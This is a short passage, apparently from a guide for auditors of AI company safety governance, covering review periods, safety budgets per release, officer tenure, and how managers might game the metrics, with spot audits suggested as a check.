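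| Safety budget per release | The budget rises by 20% while releases rise by 50%, so each release gets 20% less | Better tools have made reviews cheaper |

The auditor should look at the shortest review periods as well as the typical one, because a company may allow two weeks for most models but only one day for the launch it cares about most. Long tenure isn't always a good sign, since an officer who has served eight years without conflict may have avoided it by agreeing with everyone.

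Managers will also learn to produce good figures once the board starts asking for them. For instance, a product team could start the review period early by sending the officer a file with the important results missing. The auditor should pick a few releases each year without warning, read the whole record for each, and ask the engineers who worked on them whether the officer's review changed anything.
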